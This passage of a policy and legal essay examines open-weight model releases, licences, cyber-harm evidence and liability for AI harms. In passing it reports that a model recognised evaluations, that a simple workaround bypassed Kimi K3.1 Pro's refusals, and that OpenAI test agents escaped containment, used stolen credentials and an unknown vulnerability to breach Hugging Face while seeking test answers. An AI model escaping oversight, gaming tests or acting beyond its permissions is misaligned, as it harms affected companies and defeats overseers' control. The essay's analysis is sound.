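### The evidence behind recent releases

Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026, came with an unusually full account of its testing. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study to find the most dangerous abilities anyone could draw out of the model.

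The internal tests covered weapons and hacking, harmful requests in general, and harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. Inkling and its smaller version scored similarly to other open models on all of these tests. Among the outside testers, FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful ability easier to use. This matters because fraudsters care about convenience as well as ability. But the conclusion is about marginal risk, and it has the flaw described earlier, because if existing open models are too dangerous, a model with similar risks is too.

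Meta releases some models openly and keeps others closed. It released the first Muse Spark only as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark that can run on a laptop. Meta considered Glimmer too weak to count as frontier AI under its safety framework, but assessed it anyway.

Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces Meta's model card, which gives results on six chemistry and biology benchmarks. Glimmer did worse than Kimi K3, a much larger open model, on all six. Against two open models of about its own size, it came first on two benchmarks, including a test of laboratory protocols, where it scored 80.2% and the next best of the three scored 75.8%. Meta judged that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible.

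Meta inferred Glimmer's cyberattack risk from Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model whose risk it had rated as moderate or lower. This is a reasonable rough guide, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one task, and a skilled attacker can train a downloaded copy for that task.

According to Meta's safety report, Apollo Research found that the first Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model Apollo had examined before. This is another reason for caution about tests of the Muse models. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

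When Meta launched Glimmer, it also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). It released them about two months later as Muse Spark Open. By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping closed. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

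Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds in its framework. It put detailed results in the model card but had not yet published the full evaluation report on release day. If outside experts find a serious mistake in that report, Meta can't withdraw the model.

The extra training is also the kind of safeguard that fine-tuning removes most easily. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for fine-tuning the model. Honest users need such tools, but other people can use them to remove the model's refusals. The most useful evidence would therefore come from testing a version without its safety training, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss. Meta's announcement doesn't mention such a test.

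In July, Meta (2026) assessed the hosted Muse Spark 1.1 for dangerous abilities and separately assessed its mitigations against chemical and biological misuse. A developer can rely on such mitigations while it runs the model itself, but once it publishes the weights, it should assume that a determined attacker will remove them and still have the model's abilities.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training data. It released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of what would have been a 57.5-point gain.

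Filtering more would be difficult because a lot of hacking is ordinary programming, which a developer can't leave out of a model it wants to sell to programmers. The model's refusals offered little extra protection. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% once they used a simple workaround.

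| Model | Developer's main precaution | Evidence given | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (July 2026) | Testing, including a fine-tuning study | Results in line with other open models; four outside testers | The comparison takes the risk from existing open models as given |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Publishing a smaller, weaker model | Six chemistry and biology benchmarks against other open models | Meta inferred the cyber risk from Muse Spark 1.0 |
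| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Extra safety training; keeping the stronger Muse Wonder closed | Meta's statement that the model met its thresholds; a model card | The full report was due after an irreversible release |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Removing cyberattack material from training | Hacking score of 81% instead of 90.5% | The score is still far above the previous model's 33% |

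Thinking Machines explained its reasoning best, but its case was easier to make because Inkling wasn't among the most capable models. Meta needed stronger evidence for Muse Spark Open because it presented the model as the most capable American open model.

### What a licence can do

Muse Glimmer is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model, mainly on the condition that they keep certain notices. It disclaims liability and doesn't list any forbidden uses. Glimmer's model card describes unlawful use as "out-of-scope" and says that the model isn't meant for people under 18, but these statements don't add conditions to the licence.

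Meta's earlier Llama models came with more restrictions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Llama licence restricted use in critical infrastructure and for controlled substances, and that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, said Llama didn't meet that definition. Muse Spark Open has its own licence, with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". Many developers can use the model for free, but others presumably need an agreement with Meta. A company that releases a model with restrictions like these can also lose the EU's exemption for open models.

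To enforce an acceptable-use rule, a developer has to learn that somebody broke it, find out who, and sue them in a court with jurisdiction over them. In the bank-letter case, the developer would probably never learn of the breach, because the subscriber sends his letters by post and nothing in them identifies the model. Even if the developer found him, the threat of losing his licence is unlikely to worry him, since he has already risked prison for fraud.

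Developers may also be unable to stop misusers who act openly. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had described a military tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company said this use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it.

Acceptable-use terms work better against businesses that can be identified and found. If a company sold a Llama fine-tune as a tool for writing scam letters, Meta could demand that it stop and ask hosts to remove the model. If Meta had released the model under Apache 2.0, it would have to rely on general fraud law. A host that serves the model to paying customers also has an incentive to respect the terms, because it has assets to lose. The choice of licence can therefore affect how companies behave, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to stop criminals.

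### Where the parties stand

In an essay published on 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted the government to remove obstacles for American ones instead. The Associated Press noted that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

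Zuckerberg has an obvious commercial interest in defending open-source AI. Nolan suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But people without that interest also defend open-source AI. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's advertising business model, called Zuckerberg's essay self-serving but agreed with its defence of open-source AI, which the group considers vital to stopping oligarchs from controlling everything.

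Two weeks before the essay, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on models that people can download. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, although it didn't mention China. The signatories did accept some regulation. In the version that Microsoft published, they wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against people who unlawfully extract value from closed models.

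Many of the signatories sell what open models need to run, such as chips from Nvidia and rented computers from Microsoft. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at first and that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was among the letter's backers by 28 July. A company's position is therefore hard to predict just from whether it keeps its best models closed.

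Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) called Anthropic the clearest sceptic in the industry. Amodei, its chief executive, argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update their weights after release. Nvidia replied that people can misuse any powerful technology and that the risks "are not unique to open systems".

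Both statements are true. In July, OpenAI's closed models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent every disaster. But OpenAI could pause its training and add monitoring afterwards. Nvidia's reply doesn't address Amodei's point about what a developer can do after something goes wrong.

Researchers also disagree, mostly about how much evidence a restriction needs. Kapoor and colleagues, who proposed the marginal risk framework described earlier, also argued that open models spread power more widely and make independent research easier. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argued that for some future models the risks of publishing might outweigh the benefits, and that developers could achieve many of the same aims in other ways, such as giving researchers special access.

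The US government supported open weights in July 2024. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on such policy, found too little evidence to justify restricting them at that time. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of the risks, and be ready to act if they grew. Its judgement applied to the models of 2024 and did not settle what the government should do about much more capable ones.

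### Is the misuser the only one to blame?

Defenders of open release often compare a model to other general-purpose tools. They argue that nobody blames the maker of a word processor when a fraudster writes his letters with it. The fraudster chose his victims, told the lies and kept the money, while the developer published something that most people use honestly.

This argument is strong in the bank-letter case because a useful model has to be able to write business letters. It's hard to see what more anyone could ask of a developer that took reasonable care before release.

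The argument is weaker when a model gives people an ability that few of them had before. A developer that tests its model, finds that it can break into computer networks and publishes it anyway can foresee that people will be harmed. The attacker's guilt doesn't reduce the developer's, just as a poisoner's guilt doesn't excuse the pharmacist who left the poison cabinet open, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided.

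Developers already accept some responsibility for misuse of open-weight models after release. Thinking Machines, for example, writes that "bad actors" can use public weights, and it tested for what they might do. Such tests would have no moral purpose if only misusers were responsible.

A fair rule would judge the developer on what it knew, or should have found out, by the time it released the model. The developer wouldn't be at fault merely because someone else later used the model to commit a crime, but that person's guilt wouldn't excuse a careless release.

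### Does it matter that an equivalent model already exists?

If criminals can already download an equally capable model, publishing another one may change very little. Thinking Machines relied partly on this argument, and so did Meta for Muse Glimmer.

Two models with similar scores may not be equivalent, because they can differ in who can use them. Kimi K3 is more capable than Muse Glimmer but far too large to run on a laptop, so comparing them is of little use for judging what someone with only a laptop could do. Meta was right to include two other small models in its comparison.

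A larger problem is that some developer always has to be the first to release a given capability with open weights. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 illustrates this. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published tests comparing it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release publicly five months earlier because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous open version, had scored zero. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

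A developer that publishes a similar model today can argue, with some justification, that GLM-5.3 is already available. Z.AI could not have made that argument when it released GLM-5.3, at least if GLM-5.2 is a fair guide to what earlier open models could do. The argument therefore excuses every release except the one that did the most to spread the ability. It also gives developers a reason to rush out their own models once a rival has released one.

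Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open ones look dangerous, so independent tests of GLM-5.3 would be useful. The GLM-5.3 result is also partly inconvenient for Anthropic, though, because it means keeping Mythos Preview private delayed wide access to such abilities by only about five months.

### Do defenders need the same tools?

Network defenders can use a capable model to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). CrowdStrike, a security company, signed the letter. A bank that can't send its code to an outside firm can check it with an open model on its own computers.

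Zuckerberg made a broader version of this argument in 2024. He wrote that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors who have less, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* This might work for tasks that benefit from scale, such as scanning millions of emails for fraud. It works less well for a small hospital. Even if the state has more computing power than the attacker, the hospital doesn't, and its one overworked technician still has to install updates.

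Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that AI currently helps attackers and defenders equally. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses very little when an automated attempt fails, but a hospital that lets software rewrite its network settings could lose access to its patient records for a day.

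Chismon's point applies to closed models too, so it isn't a reason to keep weights private in every case. It does suggest that giving everyone the same tool on the same day helps attackers first. Defenders can benefit from earlier access, and even a short head start can be valuable if they use it. Martin notes that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after Western intelligence agencies warned in June about frontier AI.

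Thinking Machines recognises that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that wider access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Before any release of the weights, it proposes widening access in stages, such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on the company's own servers and early access for vetted defenders. The stages have to be short because lessons learned on one model soon go out of date. Early access also tends to go to large, well-connected organisations, so a technician at a small hospital may still have to wait for the public release.

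The defenders' argument is therefore a good reason to publish weights eventually, but not to publish them before defenders have had time to prepare.

### Evidence of harm

In November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described attacks by people using AI agents. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using security-testing software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

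This is better evidence than a laboratory test, because it comes from people who investigate real attacks. It supports the view that open models are helping criminals work faster and at lower cost. But we can't tell from it how much of the rise is due to open models.

According to the agency, some attackers used open models and others bought stolen or unauthorised access to hosted ones, but it gave no figures for either group. If most of them bought access from resellers, the rise would reflect weak account checks at closed developers more than the publication of weights. The people who wrote the software for running the attacks also contributed, though the debate about weights tends to ignore them.

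The account doesn't compare outcomes with and without open models, so it can't establish their marginal risk. Some attackers would have paid a reseller if they hadn't been able to download a model, and others might have given up. The number of reported incidents may also be misleading, because the NCSC said this software is noisy and easy to detect, so organisations may notice these attacks more often than quieter ones.

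The agency also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits the idea that potential victims can sometimes prevent harm most cheaply, though a company's customers can still be harmed if the company neglects security.

As with fraud, it would help if investigators recorded how each attacker got access to a model, although they would probably undercount open models running on attackers' own computers. Even an incomplete count would help a government decide whether to address resellers or the release of weights first.

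### What hosts and governments can still do

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other organisations still have some control over it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, looks at how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Distributors deserve this attention because they often get less than developers do.

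A weight host can refuse to list a model, remove a fine-tune that its maker advertises for crime, or ask people to identify themselves before downloading. These measures slow casual misusers but do little once copies have spread. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, and takedown requests didn't get the copies off the internet. If Hugging Face removed Meta's own page for Muse Spark Open, it would also have to find Unsloth's copies and any others under different names.

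Cloud companies have more power over the largest models, because most people have to rent access to them. Microsoft already chooses which open models its managed service will run, according to Noqta. But seven companies offered Muse Spark Open through an API on its first day, and a fraudster can use whichever is least careful. Common minimum rules for hosts would therefore help more than strict rules at one company, though they would help less as better hardware made it easier to run the models without a host. An organised gang can more easily afford the two desktop computers needed than one person defrauding pensioners can.

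Export controls depend even more on timing. Khawam argues that they can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The order that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the model. The same order would have done very little to stop the use of GLM-5.3 after its weights were released.

US export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A government that wants to control weights therefore has to act before publication or control something that people can't copy, such as advanced chips.

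American businesses and cloud hosts would probably obey a ban on Chinese models, of the kind reported in July, and would lose access to some of the best open models. Criminals would keep downloading them. Worries about espionage or dependence on China might justify such a ban, but it would do little to prevent fraud or hacking.

National rules on release have a similar limit. The United States could make Meta and Thinking Machines meet a standard before releasing a model, but not the Chinese companies Z.AI and Moonshot. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall connects the growing popularity of Chinese open models with the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. When Hall wrote, President Trump and President Xi were due to discuss AI safety. An agreement could cover future releases from both countries, but it would come too late for weights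 people have already downloaded.

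## Who can be made to pay when someone is harmed?

An agreement on future releases will not repay a pensioner who has already lost her savings. She needs a court to order somebody to repay her, and the subscriber who tricked her may have spent the money. Her lawyers will therefore consider claims against the company that sold him the assistant, the firm that fine-tuned the model, and the developer.

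### What she would have to prove

To win a negligence claim, the pensioner must usually show that the company owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it fell short, that its failure caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. If she sues over a defective product instead, she has to show that the product was unsafe, but not that anyone was careless, which is called strict liability. The difference is smaller in American cases about a product's design, because the claimant often has to show that a safer design was practical, which is close to showing carelessness.

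The company that sold the assistant dealt with the fraudster directly and could have checked who he was. The developer did not know of him, so it can more easily argue that a later event broke the causal link between its model and the victim's loss.

Responsibility would probably start with the subscriber, who lied and kept the money. But a later crime doesn't automatically end everyone else's responsibility. Courts generally ask whether the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, if a hotel clerk gives a stranger the key to a guest's room and the stranger steals from it, the hotel can't escape a claim by pointing out that the stranger committed the theft.

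The developer might also argue that nobody could have foreseen this misuse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites cases from several countries for the rule that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it comes about. As noted earlier, fraud is a kind of harm any developer could foresee.

The developer has a better argument against liability if the model refused suspicious requests at release and stopped only after someone else fine-tuned it on bank letters. A car maker isn't normally liable when a garage removes the brakes. But developers publish weights so that people can alter them, and researchers have known since 2023 that even training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

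Even if the pensioner defeated all of these arguments, she could still lose because her loss is purely financial. Courts in many countries are reluctant to make a careless company pay a stranger for that kind of loss, partly because it can spread widely. She would have a better claim for a $5,000 hospital bill for an injury than for $5,000 in stolen savings.

### What the EU's new directive covers

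The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

The new directive counts software as a product, which the old one left in doubt. Its preamble mentions AI systems and treats software in the cloud like software on the customer's computer, so a developer can't avoid the rules by offering only an API. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and, as Blycha and colleagues note, a product's ability to keep learning after release.

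| Party | When it is liable | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the finished product (the company selling the assistant) | The product is defective and causes damage that the directive covers | The defect probably arose after the sale, and not from software or updates under the maker's control |
| Maker of a component (the developer, if its model is part of the assistant) | The component is defective and makes the whole product defective | The fault lies in the design of the product around it, or in the product maker's instructions |
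| Firm that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it (perhaps the fine-tuner) | As for any manufacturer | The defect is in a part that its changes didn't affect |
| Someone who supplies free and open-source software outside any commercial activity | Never, under this directive | None needed |

Whether a modification is substantial depends first on the safety rules for that type of product. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Computing power isn't part of this test. The bank-letter fine-tune used far too little of it to make the firm a model provider under the AI Act guidelines, but could still make the firm a manufacturer under this directive if it weakened the model's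 refusals.

Under this test, a developer that wrote in its risk assessment that fine-tuning might weaken refusals would find it harder to pass responsibility to the fine-tuner than a developer that had never thought about it. A court could limit this unwanted side effect by asking what a competent assessment would have foreseen.

The directive's open-source exception covers only software supplied non-commercially. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model for free is outside the directive. If a company builds that model into a paid product, the company is liable for the model's defects, but the hobbyist still isn't. Supplying software for a price counts as commercial, and so does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. It's less clear how courts would treat a large company that gives away weights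 to attract customers to its other services. Even if a court considered that non-commercial, a restrictive licence, like the one on Muse Spark Open, might rule out the exception.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. That company can then try to recover part of it from the others, and the contract indemnities described earlier would matter at that stage. A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes the victim, and it can't pay her less because a third party, such as a fraudster, also contributed to the damage. It can pay less if she was also at fault.

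The directive also helps claimants who can't inspect a model. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it's likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules are less helpful if nobody kept logs.

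The pensioners couldn't recover their savings under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not property or data used only for work. Its preamble excludes claims based solely on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. A pensioner who developed diagnosable depression could claim for that if she could prove that a defect in the assistant had caused it. The bank whose name the subscriber used couldn't claim, because only natural persons can.

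Someone physically injured by taking a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice would have a much stronger claim. The developer could still argue that it isn't liable, because the preamble also says that information isn't a product. A court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the software or in the information it provided.

For financial loss, the pensioners would have to rely on each country's own law of negligence or fraud, so two who lose the same amount to the same letter in different countries may get different results. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. It was the measure that came closest to addressing the pensioners' problem, though they would still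 have had to prove fault under national law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### The American cases over deaths

American courts are considering these questions in lawsuits that families have brought over suicides and killings. So far there have been many allegations, a few early rulings and at least one important settlement.

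In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google, which hadn't made the app. According to Fortune (2026), lawyers for the families in this and similar cases claimed that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology at Google before they left in 2021. Google rehired both founders in August 2024 and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

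In May 2025 the federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. She also let claims against Google go forward, including the theory that it had supplied a component and helped build it into the app. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so she did not decide whether Google had done these things.

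Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The earlier ruling can still help later claimants because it shows that an upstream company can have trouble getting out of such a case early. But no jury decided whether Google's contribution was enough to make it pay.

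OpenAI has no API customer to blame in *Raine v. OpenAI*, because it ran both the model and the app. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had advised their son on methods of suicide and offered to help with his note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In its answer that November, OpenAI pleaded, among other things, that any harm came at least partly from his misuse and unauthorised use of ChatGPT, and that its terms required a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm.

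OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the teenager's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also claimed that he had tricked the chatbot by pretending his questions were for a character, according to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*.

The causation argument seems stronger than the one about terms of use. If he would have died without ChatGPT, the family's claim fails however defective the product was. But a rule against using a chatbot for self-harm is evidence that OpenAI expected some people to try, which makes it hard to call the misuse unforeseeable. The 100 warnings help OpenAI by showing that it had built in a precaution, but they also help the family, who can ask why the conversations continued after the system had detected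 the danger so often.

In February 2026, a California court joined twelve such cases for pretrial work, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless.

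A federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under the influence of ChatGPT. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while related state cases went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide who was responsible. The case is closer to the bank letters than *Raine* is, because the mother, like the pensioners, was harmed by someone else's use of the model.

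A company in the middle of a longer supply chain can also face a claim. Blycha and colleagues cite the earlier case of *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in July 2024 allowed a job applicant to argue that the supplier of a screening tool had acted as the employers' agent. If that argument succeeds at trial, a software supplier could be liable to applicants it has never dealt with.

State governments have avoided some of the difficulties of proving causation by suing over misleading statements. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In such a suit, the state may not have to prove exactly how a model contributed to a particular death. These suits also give developers a reason to state the limits of their safety claims. For example,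 "We block 99% of fraud attempts on our API" would be easier to defend, legally and logically, than the same claim without "on our API".

### Blaming the AI, and changing the rules

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers fine-tuners because they modify a model.

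AB 316 doesn't change the rest of the claim. A defendant may still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. In the bank-letter case, the developer could blame the fine-tuner and the subscriber, and the fine-tuner could blame the developer. The law stops all of them from blaming the model alone, a habit Singhal criticised, but it doesn't set how much each must pay.

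Other proposals would change which lawsuits can succeed. The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer could also be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI systems at work. The developer would be immune from many claims as long as it had published enough about the system's design and limits and hadn't been reckless. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

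An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for the largest disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. To qualify, a developer would need to have published safety and transparency reports, and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Rewarding publication has some appeal, but the bill would protect a developer that was careless but not reckless from the claims that could bankrupt it, while it could still have to pay for a single injury.

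### When there is no user to blame

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the filing as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents in a supposedly isolated environment. OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

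With no customer, fine-tuner or user involved, the arguments about later wrongdoers, misuse and alteration do not apply. The remaining questions are whether OpenAI took enough care and told the truth about it.

Bonta, the California Attorney General, alleges that OpenAI did neither. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He says the company deliberately omits or removes safeguards during such experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that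 it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it was cooperating with the attorney general, but Bonta accuses it of obstructing the investigation. No court has yet decided which account is right.

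The point about other labs, even if true, is a weak defence to a claim of carelessness. If every lab knew that its agents might escape, each had more reason to prepare. The point could matter more when a court decides which precautions would have been reasonable, since judges often look at what others in an industry do, although they can find that a whole industry has been careless.

Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Traditional examples of public nuisance include blocked roads and polluted rivers. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants the judge to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

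Those penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one for each Californian who read a misleading statement, the total could reach billions of dollars. The penalties go to the public authorities, so Hugging Face would probably have to sue separately to recover its own costs. It couldn't use the EU directive, which doesn't protect companies or apply to experimental models that nobody has put on the market.

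OpenAI could dispute whether AB 316 applies, because the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the plaintiff here is the state. The law otherwise seems to fit this case, since nobody told the agents to attack. Even if AB 316 doesn't apply, saying that the agents acted by themselves would be a weak defense against an accusation that OpenAI failed to contain them.

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued five AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents in which models allegedly acted without human intervention, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want an injunction, so this suit wouldn't compensate victims of those incidents either.

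| Case | Main allegation | Ruling | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | An app's design contributed to a boy's death, and Google helped to make it | May 2025: claims about the app's design, and claims against Google, may proceed | Settled in January 2026 |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases, including *Raine* | ChatGPT was defective and contributed to deaths and psychological harm | February 2026: one court will handle the pretrial work | 33 cases by 1 December 2026 |
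| Federal case over a killing and suicide | ChatGPT played a part in both deaths | April 2026: the case needn't wait for the state courts | Allowed to continue |
| Eight states against OpenAI | False claims of safety, and harm to children | None at filing | Filed on 14 October 2026 |
| California against OpenAI | Unsafe testing and misleading statements | None at filing | Filed on 16 November 2026 |
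| Nonprofits against five developers | Unfair business practices | None at filing | Filed in November 2026 |

### How scholars would divide the bill

Some scholars would start from product liability law's rules on components, because that law has long dealt with supply chains. In American law, the maker of a sound component generally isn't liable just because somebody else built a dangerous product with it. A steel company, for example, isn't liable for injuries caused by a badly designed ladder. It can be liable if the steel was defective, or if it took a substantial part in designing the ladder and that made the ladder unsafe. Garcia's lawyers made the second argument against Google.

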